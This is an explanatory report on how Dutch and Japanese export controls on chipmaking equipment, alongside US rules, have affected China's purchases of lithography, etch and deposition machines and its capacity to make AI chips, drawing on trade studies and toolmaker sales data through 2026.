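# The measured effect of Japanese and Dutch chip-equipment controls on China's supply of AI chips

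## Which chipmaking machines did the Netherlands and Japan restrict, and what do they do?

Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States build most of the small set of highly specialised machines that chip factories depend on. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped licensing exports of the most advanced type to China. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments began requiring export licences for more types, some months after the United States did the same for its own machines. All three governments cite the military uses of advanced chips as their reason.

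The restrictions also matter for AI. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs the Ascend line of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, now makes their processors on largely foreign equipment. If SMIC cannot buy or replace that equipment, China should end up with fewer AI chips, and its AI labs with less computing power. Estimates of how much less differ widely. The export controls are separate rules with different dates, technical thresholds and gaps, and the estimates differ partly because people treat these rules as one. Understanding most of the gaps requires knowing roughly how a chip is made.

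### How a factory builds a chip

A logic chip (one that computes, unlike a memory chip, which stores data) starts as a blank silicon disc called a wafer, 300 millimetres across in modern factories. The factory builds the circuit upwards, first the transistors and then many layers of metal wiring, and repeats the same three operations for nearly every layer.

First, a deposition machine lays a thin film of metal or insulator over the whole wafer. Lithography then prints a pattern on it. A machine called a track coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive lacquer. A scanner shines light through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern, and projects a shrunken image onto the resist, patch by patch. The track then develops the resist, which typically washes away where the light fell. Next, an etching machine uses a plasma, or sometimes a liquid, to remove the film wherever resist no longer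 covers it. The factory strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and starts on the next film. Between these steps, other machines heat the wafer for an instant (annealing), check for defects, and measure whether the new layer lines up with the old one. An advanced chip goes through about a thousand steps over two or three months before the factory cuts the wafer into dies, the individual pieces of silicon.

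How fine a pattern the scanner can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on how wide a cone of light its lens takes in, a number called the numerical aperture. The Dutch regulation of 2023, which the government gazette printed as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), defines a scanner's resolution like this:

$$\text{smallest feature} = \frac{0.25 \times \text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

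Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography has been the main method for the last fifteen years. It uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) and keeps a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. The formula then gives a resolution of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm. A "dry" scanner, which uses the same light without water, has an aperture of at most about 0.93 and reaches 52 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm and reaches about 10 nm even with a much smaller aperture.

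Each 36 nm line needs a 36 nm gap beside it, so an immersion scanner can print at best one line every 72 nm in a single exposure. That is too coarse for the 7 nm-class chips at issue, whose tightest wiring repeats about every 40 nm and whose fins, the upright ridges of silicon that form the transistors, repeat about every 30 nm. The "7 nm" is the name of a generation, or node, not the size of any feature on the chip. A factory without EUV makes such fine wiring and fins by multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer through several coarser operations.

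One way is to print and etch every second line, coat the wafer again, then print and etch the lines in between. Another is to print coarse lines, deposit an even film over them, and etch straight down until the film remains only on the side walls. The factory then removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls for each one, at half the original spacing. Starting from 72 nm, one such cycle gives 36 nm, which is fine enough for the wiring, and a second gives 18 nm, which is finer than the fins need. Because this method produces only long parallel lines, the factory needs extra exposures to cut them to length.

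A layer that EUV might print with one exposure and one etch can take three or four exposures on an immersion scanner, with several more etches and one or two more films. A factory that works this way needs more scanners, etch machines and deposition machines to make the same number of wafers, so a ban on etch and deposition machines hurts it more than it would hurt a factory with EUV. It also depends heavily on overlay, the accuracy with which a machine places a new pattern on an existing one. If two interleaved exposures are meant to leave wires 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, an overlay error of 1.5 nm narrows one gap by 7.5 percent, and an error of 2.4 nm narrows it by 12 percent, before counting any other errors. Dutch, Japanese and US regulators set their overlay limits for immersion scanners at those two values, 1.5 nm and 2.4 nm.

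### Who makes the machines

The five largest toolmakers hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to the US House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained their sales data. ASML, a Dutch company, has about 83 percent of the lithography market. It is the only company that makes EUV scanners, and it depends on a single German supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT, for the optics. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, sells tracks and machines for etch, deposition and cleaning. The other three are American. Lam Research makes etch, deposition and cleaning tools, Applied Materials makes nearly everything except scanners and tracks, and KLA specialises in inspection and measurement.

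ASML's only real competitors in lithography are Nikon and Canon, both Japanese. They mostly make machines for older nodes, though Nikon also builds immersion scanners. Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Several smaller Japanese companies are important in specific areas: Screen in wafer cleaning, Kokusai Electric in furnaces that deposit films on many wafers at once, and Lasertec in inspecting EUV masks. The Netherlands has a second major toolmaker, ASM International, which specialises in deposition.

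No company outside the Netherlands and Japan can sell China a good lithography scanner. In etch and deposition, Japan's Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies Lam and Applied. An American ban on an etch tool would hold by itself if the tool had no foreign rival, but if Tokyo Electron also made the tool or could develop it, the sale would move to Japan. The lack of other scanner suppliers and the competition in etch and deposition both shaped the order in which the rules arrived.

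### The rules in order

The first machines to be restricted were EUV scanners, which the Dutch government stopped licensing for export to China in 2019, according to CSIS. Verdict's *Export control over ASML tools to return to Dutch government* adds that no Chinese customer has ever been allowed one. The government made this decision under existing licensing rules, so there is no new regulation to cite. It probably still limits what Chinese factories can do more than any other restriction.

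The United States acted next, alone, on 7 October 2022, with rules aimed at advanced memory and logic chips at 16 nm or below. Selling eleven types of machine that only advanced factories need to any buyer in China now required a licence, which the Commerce Department would by default refuse for Chinese-owned companies. Many more types of machine, used for both older and advanced chips, could still be sold freely unless the receiving factory made advanced chips. For those factories, the default refusal covered every machine. According to CSIS, SMIC's 14 nm factories, for example, could no longer buy any American tool, while its 28 nm factories lost access only to the eleven advanced types. The department reviewed applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries.

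The eleven types had no foreign substitutes at the time, but there was a danger that Dutch or Japanese firms would develop some. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding. Its text has never been published, but sources with knowledge of it told CSIS that it covered restricting advanced lithography and not filling the gaps that American firms had left.

Japan's rules took effect first, on 23 July 2023. The trade ministry METI's summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), lists 23 items: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etch and cleaning, and one each for annealing and inspection. The rules cover exports to every country, although press reports mentioned only China, as CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* points out. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行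 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reports that exporters can use a simplified procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, but need individual permission for sales to China. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), reads the draft rules as still allowing one type of bulk licence for China, for repeat exports to a customer with whom the exporter already has an ongoing relationship.

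The Japanese list is narrower for a country in China's position than its 23 entries suggest. In the item-by-item list that Nakagawa and colleagues translated, five entries concern equipment or parts for EUV only: two for pellicles (the membranes that keep dust off an EUV mask) and the machines that make them, one for tracks that process EUV resist, one for coating mask blanks and one for testing masks. A factory with no EUV scanner has no use for any of them, though a Chinese programme to build EUV scanners would. Every scanner works with a track beside it, and Japan dominates track production, but the list covers only EUV tracks, and the 2024 and 2025 revisions added none for DUV. Other entries do affect 7 nm-class production, such as those for tools that fill narrow contacts with metal or deposit the insulator between closely spaced wires. One entry covered all immersion scanners, with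 no condition on overlay.

The Dutch regulation followed on 1 September 2023. It requires a licence to export the listed machines from the Netherlands to any destination outside the European Union, and applicants must name the recipient and the end user. The Dutch government also describes its measure as country-neutral in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023). The central entry covers scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international agreement on which most such lists rest, used a constant of 0.35 in the resolution formula, which gives an immersion scanner a resolution of 50 nm and puts it outside a 45 nm limit. The Dutch entry uses 0.25, which brings every immersion scanner within the limit but leaves every dry one outside, so overlay determines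 which immersion scanners the entry covers.

In practice the entry covered ASML's NXT:2000i and all later models in that series, as the company confirmed in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement*. The regulation also listed EUV pellicles and three kinds of deposition machine: one for the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage, one for growing crystalline silicon and silicon-germanium, and one for filling gaps narrower than 25 nm with insulator. The Dutch trade paper Computable names ASM International as the other company affected. The regulation did not list etching machines, which are not a Dutch speciality. The government expected 24 licence applications initially and about 20 a year after that, and described the items as a small part of the companies' product range.

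Shipments to China continued after the Dutch regulation took effect in September 2023. ASML received licences to keep delivering the listed scanners until the end of 2023, and expected to deliver almost none from January 2024, as reported in TMTPost's *ASML* (2023). The government then partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, cutting deliveries short for a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024). A before-and-after comparison of machine sales that uses September 2023 as its break point would wrongly count four months of licensed deliveries as sales made after shipments stopped.

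A larger problem was that the 2023 Dutch regulation did not cover the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion scanners, because their overlay is coarser than the 1.50 nm limit. According to the commentary site Domino Theory, SMIC and Huawei use these machines to make China's most advanced chips by multi-patterning.

The United States closed part of that gap with new rules, published on 17 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, that also restricted these mid-range scanners. After discussions with the US government, ASML understood that the restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories. Domino Theory attributes US control over these Dutch machines to the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims authority over foreign goods that derive from American technology. But the provision ASML cites, section 734.4(a)(3) of the US export regulations, belongs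 to a separate but related set of rules on American content. Normally a foreign-built machine comes under US law through those rules only if American parts make up more than a set share of its value. For these scanners, the threshold is zero if they are going to an advanced factory in China, so one American part is enough. The provision no longer applies if the exporting country puts the machine on its own control list.

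A Dutch amendment in force since 7 September 2024, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), extended export controls to immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. ASML then had to apply to the Dutch government instead of the US government for licences to export its NXT:1970i and 1980i scanners, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). The Dutch government expected nine extra applications at first and then five a year. The United States already restricted sales of these scanners to advanced Chinese factories, so for those buyers the amendment moved licensing to the Dutch government. It also introduced a licence requirement for sales to all other Chinese buyers.

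On 8 September 2024, Japan narrowed its control on immersion scanners from all models to those with an overlay of 2.4 nm or better, the same threshold the Dutch had adopted a day earlier by tightening their rule. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) gives the wish for a level playing field as the reason. Japan's rule had been stricter on scanners than the Dutch one for more than a year, but the practical difference was probably small because Nikon sells few immersion scanners compared with ASML. The same revision adjusted the deposition entries, in part to cover vertical furnaces that process a stack of wafers at once.

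In December 2024 the US Commerce Department added two dozen types of chipmaking equipment to its controls and put some 140 organisations on the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. New foreign direct product rules extended the controls to equipment made anywhere in the world if it contains even one chip produced with American technology. The department exempted equipment exported from some thirty countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from these rules, on the understanding that those countries have comparable controls of their own. The exemption does not cover machines or parts shipped from the United States.

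Whether the Dutch and Japanese controls are comparable depends on what the two countries added in 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), a Dutch amendment in force since 1 April 2025, added machines that factories use to find production errors. It covers inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, and systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm. It also added cleaning and deposition tools, software that corrects the patterns on DUV masks, and equipment that raises the output of a controlled scanner by 1 percent or more. The last item is restricted because a factory that cannot buy another scanner can still try to get more wafers an hour from the ones it has.

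Japan's revision of 28 May 2025 closely matches the Dutch controls on measuring equipment, with the same figures of 21 nm, 0.5 nm and 1 percent. METI's briefing, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), also lists new entries for etch, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools, and for nanoimprint machines, which stamp a pattern instead of projecting it and which Canon has been trying to sell as an alternative to EUV. The revision also loosened the conditions that define a controlled etch tool, so more models are now covered. For example, the plate that holds the wafer now needs only ten separately heated zones, where the old text required twenty. A software entry covers programs that design or manufacture chips by multi-patterning, and it is the only entry on either country's list that explicitly names this Chinese workaround.

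The scope of the controls has changed little since. On 15 November 2025, the scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less and some deposition tools moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list (Staatscourant, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025*, 2025). The NXT:1970i and 1980i, the measuring equipment and the other deposition tools stayed under Dutch national rules. The three goods that Japan added to its controls in February 2026 are a peptide synthesiser, certain metal powders and a type of programmable module, according to METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025), and none of them is a chipmaking tool. The MATCH Act, which would restrict ASML's business in China far more severely, was still a bill in late November 2026 (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

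### What stayed legal to sell

Export-control lawyers distinguish countrywide controls, which cover every buyer in China, from end-user controls, which cover only named companies or factories of a certain kind. Everything on the Dutch and Japanese lists is formally under a countrywide control, because every sale needs a licence. Licences for China are in effect always refused for EUV and, since January 2024, for the NXT:2000i and later. For the NXT:1970i and 1980i, the decision depends on the buyer, so a countrywide licence requirement can work in practice as an end-user control. The Select Committee on the CCP describes such older immersion scanners as banned only for specific Chinese companies.

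The distinction between a countrywide ban and an end-user control matters because the same NXT:1980i can print 28 nm chips or, more slowly, 7 nm ones. Customs officers can enforce a countrywide ban by checking the model number, but enforcing an end-user control requires knowing which factory will use the machine, what that factory makes, and whether either will change after delivery.

| Machine | Main makers | Rule on sales to China | In force | Remaining gap |
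|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | ASML | Dutch refusal of licences | 2019 | None |
| Immersion DUV, overlay up to 1.50 nm (NXT:2000i and later) | ASML | Dutch licence; on the EU list since November 2025 | 1 September 2023 | Licensed deliveries until the end of 2023 |
| Immersion DUV, overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, 1980i) | ASML | US rule for advanced factories, then Dutch licence for all buyers | 17 November 2023; 7 September 2024 | Licensed sales to factories that make older chips |
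| Japanese immersion DUV | Nikon | Japanese licence | 23 July 2023; limited to overlay of 2.4 nm or better since 8 September 2024 | Scanners with coarser overlay |
| Dry DUV scanners | ASML, Nikon, Canon | Not on the Dutch or Japanese list | – | Open |
| Tracks | Tokyo Electron | Japanese licence, for EUV tracks only | 23 July 2023 | Tracks for DUV |
| Japanese etch, deposition, annealing and cleaning tools | Tokyo Electron, Screen, Kokusai Electric | Japanese licence for listed types | 23 July 2023; widened 28 May 2025 | Tools below the thresholds |
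| Dutch deposition tools | ASM International | Dutch licence for listed types | 1 September 2023; widened 1 April 2025 | Tools below the thresholds |
| Inspection and overlay measurement | KLA, ASML, Japanese firms | US, Dutch and Japanese licences | Dutch from 1 April 2025; Japanese from 28 May 2025 | Less sensitive instruments |
| American etch, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA | US countrywide list, plus a ban on all tools for advanced factories | October 2022; widened November 2023 and December 2024 | Unlisted tools for factories that make older chips |

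Dry scanners cannot print the finest layers of a 7 nm-class chip, but they are the sensible and cheaper choice for its many coarser layers. An advanced factory therefore needs both dry scanners and scanners that can print the finest layers, and it can still buy the dry ones.

The widest gap between the rules is that the United States restricts equipment by machine and by factory, while the Netherlands and Japan restrict it mainly by machine. For example, Lam Research may not sell an advanced SMIC factory even an ordinary etch machine that falls below every performance threshold, because the US rule bars all American equipment from such a factory, listed or not. Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese list contains a similar rule, so Tokyo Electron can sell an equivalent machine as long as the model isn't on the Japanese list. The Select Committee on the CCP concluded from the toolmakers' own figures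 that non-American firms were free to sell Chinese companies billions of dollars' worth of equipment a year that their American competitors could not supply. The committee wants tighter rules and so has reason to stress this difference, but the texts of the rules confirm it.

The Dutch regulation also covers components specially designed for the listed machines and the technology needed to use them, which gives the Dutch government some control over scanners that China already owns.

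### From machines to computing power

All these rules act on machines, and a count of machines that China failed to buy says little by itself about AI. Several links lie between the two. The machines China has bought, and can keep running, set its working capacity, which the industry measures in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers a factory begins to process. Capacity and yield, the share of dies that work, set the number of good dies. Those become finished chips only after packaging, which joins the processor dies to each other and to their HBM and ruins some of them in the process. As a formula:

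$$\text{chips per year} = \frac{12 \times \text{wafer starts per month} \times \text{dies per wafer} \times \text{die yield}}{\text{dies per chip}} \times \text{packaging yield}$$

In an invented example, a line that starts 1,000 wafers a month, cuts 80 dies from each and finds half of them good makes 480,000 good dies a year. If each chip uses two dies, that is enough for 240,000 chips before packaging losses. If the yield halves, so does the output, even with the same machines running just as much. If there is only enough HBM for 100,000 chips, the remaining good dies go into storage, no matter how many machines ASML has delivered. The same line can also make phone processors, so Huawei has to decide how much of its capacity to use for Ascend.

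The last link is the computing power that Chinese labs have. It depends on the number and quality of the chips that reach them, and on what they can buy, rent or smuggle from abroad. Analysts usually express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply the same power on paper. At every link, the effect of the controls is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them, and only what happened can be observed. For instance, SMIC bought machines early because it expected a ban, so even purchases made before a rule took effect are partly a result of it.

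## Did China buy fewer machines after the controls?

China spent much more on foreign chipmaking machines after the controls of 2022 and 2023 than before them, but it stopped getting the scanner models that the Dutch government had restricted. Export statistics and the toolmakers' accounts both show the rise in spending, while only figures for individual models show the missing scanners.

### Japan's exports after July 2023

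*The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, by Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, tests whether the Japanese rules of 23 July 2023 reduced exports of chipmaking machines to China. It finds that exports rose.

A plain before-and-after comparison would mix the effect of the rules with everything else that happened in 2023. The economists therefore made three comparisons at once, using Japan's monthly export records for 151 countries from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared exports after the rules with exports before, exports to China and Hong Kong with exports to the 42 countries that still enjoy a simplified procedure, and chipmaking machines with 27 similar products that the rules left alone, such as machines for making blank wafers. In simplified form, their equation is:

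$$\text{exports}_{cpt} = \exp(\gamma_A A + \gamma_E E + \gamma_U U + u_{cp} + u_{pt} + u_{ct})$$

*c* is the destination country, *p* the product and *t* the month. *A* equals 1 only for chipmaking machines going to China between April and July 2023, when Japan had announced the rules but not yet applied them. *E* equals 1 for the same exports from August 2023, and *U* equals 1 for them from October 2022, when the American rules began. The three *u* terms control for a country's usual demand for a product, worldwide changes affecting that product in a given month, and changes affecting a country's machinery imports as a whole. The full equation has matching terms for other countries that need individual licences. A coefficient γ corresponds to a proportional change in exports of e^γ − 1.

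In the main version γ_E is 0.562, so exports to China were about 75 percent higher after the rules took effect than the comparison would predict. The estimate is 70 percent after allowing for seasonal patterns and 78 percent after allowing for separate long-run trends. Exports were already 21 to 27 percent higher than predicted between the announcement and July. These estimates are imprecise (the standard error on the 75 percent figure implies a range from about 28 to 140 percent), but all of them are increases.

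The economists write in their abstract that the restriction increased exports, but their design can't support that claim. A licence requirement can hardly make a factory want more of a controlled machine, so something else probably drove the increase. The two obvious candidates are a boom in factory building particular to China and a slump in the comparison group. None of the three *u* terms would absorb the boom, because it affected only chipmaking machines and only in China. Exports to the 42 comparison countries fell after March 2023, mainly because Taiwan bought less, which makes China's purchases look higher by comparison.

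The data also don't distinguish controlled from uncontrolled machines, because Japanese trade statistics put every kind of chipmaking machine under a single code. If controlled models had made up a tenth of sales to China and those sales had stopped entirely, an 11 percent rise in everything else would have offset the loss. For example, the only inspection tool on Japan's 2023 list is for EUV masks, which China hardly needs, yet Japan's exports of inspection equipment to China rose by 79 to 110 percent. The increase must have come almost entirely from tools that the rules did not cover.

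Chinese import records are more detailed, with ten codes for chipmaking machines, and Hayakawa and colleagues repeated the exercise with those. The results are mixed:

- Imports of Japanese steppers, a simpler kind of lithography machine, were about five to eight times higher after July 2023 than the comparison predicts. The economists suggest that these were older models outside the controls, perhaps for factories making power chips for electric cars.
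- Imports of Japanese machines for physical vapour deposition, which coats wafers with metal, fell by 65 to 70 percent. This is the best sign in the study of a control that reduced sales, although such machines were not among Japan's main exports to China.
- Imports of other Japanese lithography machines more than doubled between the announcement and July, then showed no clear change. Buyers rushing to beat a deadline would produce this pattern.
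- Imports of Dutch lithography machines in the same category were six to ten times higher after 1 September 2023, because ASML still had permission to ship until the end of the year.

Japan's average exports of chipmaking machinery to China from August to December 2023 were well above the level that the study's comparison predicts, though one report from the time seems to contradict the study. Kishikawa (2023), in *August 2023 Trade Statistics*, reported a major decline in Japan's total exports of this machinery that August and attributed it to the new controls. Daiwa Institute of Research's *July 2023 Trade Statistics* (2023) had recorded sharp growth in the exports to China a month earlier. A rush before 23 July and a short pause after it would explain both reports.

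The study rules out a general collapse in Japan's machine trade with China in the first five months after the controls. It does not show how many controlled machines China failed to buy, or what happened from 2024 onwards.

### What the toolmakers sold

The Select Committee on the CCP found from company figures that the five largest toolmakers sold China $38 billion worth of machines and services in their 2024 financial years, 66 percent more than in 2022. That implies sales of about $23 billion in 2022. China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25 percent to 39 percent.

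The increase in lithography was even steeper. China bought 26 percent of the immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2022, 45 percent in 2023 and 70 percent in 2024. Its share of dry scanners rose from 36 to 64 percent over the same period. These shares are by unit. In 2024 China bought 59 percent of all ASML's lithography machines but accounted for only 36 percent of its revenue, partly because China cannot buy EUV scanners, the most expensive machines.

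The committee's data also show that Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which the Dutch government restricted from September 2023, dropped to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which can also make 7 nm-class chips, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The rule worked as written, but Chinese factories responded by buying the best scanner they could still get.

Annual shares for ASML and Tokyo Electron show when the surge began and ended. ASML's annual reports give its figures for 2022 and 2023, and *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports the company's October forecast for 2026. Tokyo Electron's figures are less tidy because its financial year ends in March and the earliest figures, reported by Fortune (2023), cover single quarters. Later figures come from TrendForce, Envalith and, for the quarters of 2024 and 2026, ifeng's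 *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | 24% (July–September) |
| 2023 | 26% | 43% (July–September) |
| 2024 | 36% | 50% (April–June, the peak); 42% (year to March 2025) |
| 2025 | About a third | 34% (year to March 2026) |
| 2026 | About 20% (forecast) | 27% (January–March) |

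China's share of ASML's sales varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It reached 42 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Taipei Times (2025), and was 19 percent two quarters later. Comparing only two quarters can therefore make the controls look very effective or completely ineffective, depending on which quarters are chosen. ASML's own chief executive misjudged the timing, expecting China to make up a bit over 25 percent of machine sales in 2025, when the share was about a third.

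### Why purchases rose

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen writes that Chinese chipmakers most likely stockpiled machines because they expected further bans. He cites toolmakers' remarks to investors in the summer of 2024. The chief executives of ASML and ASM International both said that Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had, and a Lam Research executive described customers building up inventory. Allen infers that many machines were still waiting to be installed. If he is right, sales figures from 2023 and 2024 overstate how much working capacity China had gained by then.

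The timing of the rules gave buyers a strong reason to hurry. Japan's rules took effect nine and a half months after the American rules of October 2022. The Dutch rules took effect almost eleven months after the American ones, and licensed deliveries continued for another four months. Factories making older chips could buy the NXT:1980i without a licence for 23 months. For much of this time, buyers knew roughly what was coming, because Japan and the Netherlands had both announced their plans by the end of March 2023.

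Heise's *Lithography systems* reports ASML's explanation that it had "underserved" China before 2022 and that the later surge cleared a backlog of old orders. This is plausible for 2023, when chipmakers elsewhere were buying less and ASML could deliver. It explains 2024 and 2025 less well, unless the backlog was very large. ASML also has an interest in this explanation, because panic buying would strengthen the case for tighter rules.

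Stockpiling and backlogs affected when China bought its machines, but China was also building many factories for older chips and would have needed machines for these anyway. Tokyo Electron attributed the 2023 jump in China's share of its sales to demand for less advanced equipment, according to Fortune. China's share of ASML's dry scanners also rose, from about a third to nearly two thirds, although neither the Netherlands nor Japan has restricted them. The simpler explanation is that buyers needed the scanners for their factories, though some may also have feared a future ban. Allen similarly thinks the controls pushed Chinese chipmakers towards older nodes without changing their overall demand for equipment much.

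A third possibility is that Dutch and Japanese companies took over sales that American companies had to give up. The Select Committee on the CCP examined sales to Chinese chip companies that were on a US government blacklist at the time of the sale. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to such companies fell by 56 percent, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively. These sales were generally legal.

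The tripling overstates the shift, though, because the US added more companies to its blacklists during those years, including the memory maker YMTC in December 2022. Sales to an existing customer could therefore start counting as sales to a blacklisted company even if that customer bought no more machines than before. The same reclassification affected the American companies' figures, which fell anyway, so the contrast between the two groups is real, though its size is uncertain.

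Any switch from American to Japanese and Dutch machines is also too small to explain the surge in China's spending. ASML's scanners have no American rival, so their sales did not replace American ones. Even if all of Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion had replaced American sales, it would account for about 8 percent of the $15 billion increase. American companies did not lose the Chinese market either. According to CSIS, revenue at the three American toolmakers grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). They could also sell to SMIC with a licence. Between 2021 and 2024, one toolmaker applied to the Commerce Department for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates. The department granted 110 and refused 22, though the committee thinks the licences were very likely not for advanced equipment.

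A billion dollars' worth of etch and deposition machines matters more in a factory that makes AI chips than in one that makes chips for washing machines. Gap-filling added little to China's total spending on machines, but it may have helped a fair amount at the few factories the controls were meant to stop.

### Buying by Huawei-linked factories

Some of the largest buyers' purchases are hard to attribute to a single explanation. Five blacklisted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024: SMIC's Beijing company, YMTC, SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn. The Select Committee on the CCP describes the last three as parts of a hidden network of factories working for Huawei. Its evidence includes ownership records showing that the Shenzhen government body that owns SwaySure and PST also owns Pengxinwei (PXW), a logic chipmaker in Huawei's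 network, and SiCarrier, a toolmaker close to Huawei.

The United States blacklisted PXW in December 2022 but did not add SwaySure, PST and SiEn until December 2024. Until then, American companies could sell most ordinary machines to those three companies without a licence, and it seems that they did. Lam's sales to companies already on a blacklist fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to all the companies that were on the lists by February 2025 rose by $2 billion in the same year, to $3.7 billion. The committee reads this as a shift from old customers to new ones playing the same role. So the American end-user controls also had gaps, at least until the United States listed the new customers.

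A new factory of this kind officially makes older chips, so its purchases count as growth in older-node capacity. If it later uses its NXT:1980i scanners for 7 nm-class production, or passes them to a factory that does, the same purchases will look like stockpiling for advanced chips. Sales figures don't show which description is right, because that depends on what the factory does with the scanners years after delivery.

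After the December 2024 listings, ASML and Tokyo Electron could still supply the blacklisted companies in most cases, but their sales to them were below the 2024 level in the first months of 2025. The committee could not tell whether the two suppliers had decided to sell less to these companies or had only postponed deliveries.

### What total spending leaves out

Both sides of the debate judge the controls by China's total spending, which is a poor measure because the Dutch and Japanese rules cover particular models. A factory that cannot buy an NXT:2100i can spend the same money on an NXT:1980i, several dry scanners or a cleaning line without changing the total.

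An effective control can increase spending, because a factory that uses multi-patterning instead of EUV needs more machines to make the same number of wafers. Part of the $38 billion may therefore be a cost the controls imposed on China rather than a sign that they failed. No one has published an estimate of how large that part is.

US export data also omit many of the machines that American toolmakers sell to China, because they are made in places such as Singapore and Malaysia and shipped from there. In 2016 the three big American companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times as large as recorded US exports. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, according to CSIS, which attributes much of the change to companies legally avoiding rules that applied only to exports from American soil. Earlier trade studies that Hayakawa and colleagues review found that American rules cut US exports of chipmaking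 machines to China, but some of that apparent cut was probably machines being shipped from other countries instead.

A better measure would count the machines by model and by factory, and compare those counts with what the factories would have bought without the controls. Only the toolmakers and the licensing authorities have records that detailed. The committee's figures for the NXT:2050i, 2100i and 1980i are the closest public data, but they cover only one company.

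### Why sales fell in 2026

In October 2025 ASML (2025) forecast that its sales to China would fall significantly in 2026 from their very high level in the previous two years. By January 2026 it had put China's likely share of its sales at about 20 percent, as Tom's Hardware reports, and it repeated that figure in October 2026.

Most of the drop in China's share of ASML's sales, from a third to a fifth, comes from growth in sales elsewhere. ASML expects total sales of €44 to 45 billion in 2026, about 36 percent more than in 2025, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). That implies sales of about €32.7 billion in 2025, of which China's third was about €10.9 billion. If China spent the same amount in 2026, its share would still fall to 24 or 25 percent. A 20 percent share would be about €8.9 billion, so China's spending would fall by about 18 percent. The fall may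 be smaller, since ASML often gives regional shares for machines alone, without servicing. Either way, China would still spend more with ASML than in 2023, when it spent about €7.3 billion.

The growth elsewhere is connected with the controls. 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026) reports that ASML expects its EUV revenue to rise by more than 45 percent in 2026. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy EUV machines because of a 2019 Dutch decision. The later rules are a less likely cause of the 2026 decline. The last Dutch restriction on scanners took effect in September 2024, and China's share of ASML's sales reached 42 percent a year later. Similarly, Japan widened its control list in May 2025, and China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose to 40.3 percent in the following July–September quarter, according to *Tokyo Electron raises full-year guidance after strong Q2 results*.

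The timing fits better with Chinese factories having already bought much of what they needed. Tokyo Electron's China share had already dropped by 8.4 percentage points, to 34.3 percent, in the first quarter of 2025. The company told investors that it had shipped some orders early and that investment by "emerging customers" in China had passed its peak, according to AllMind's *TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Demand for ASML's immersion scanners also weakened during 2025. China had been buying most of them, so a likely reason is that Chinese factories had machines they had not yet installed.

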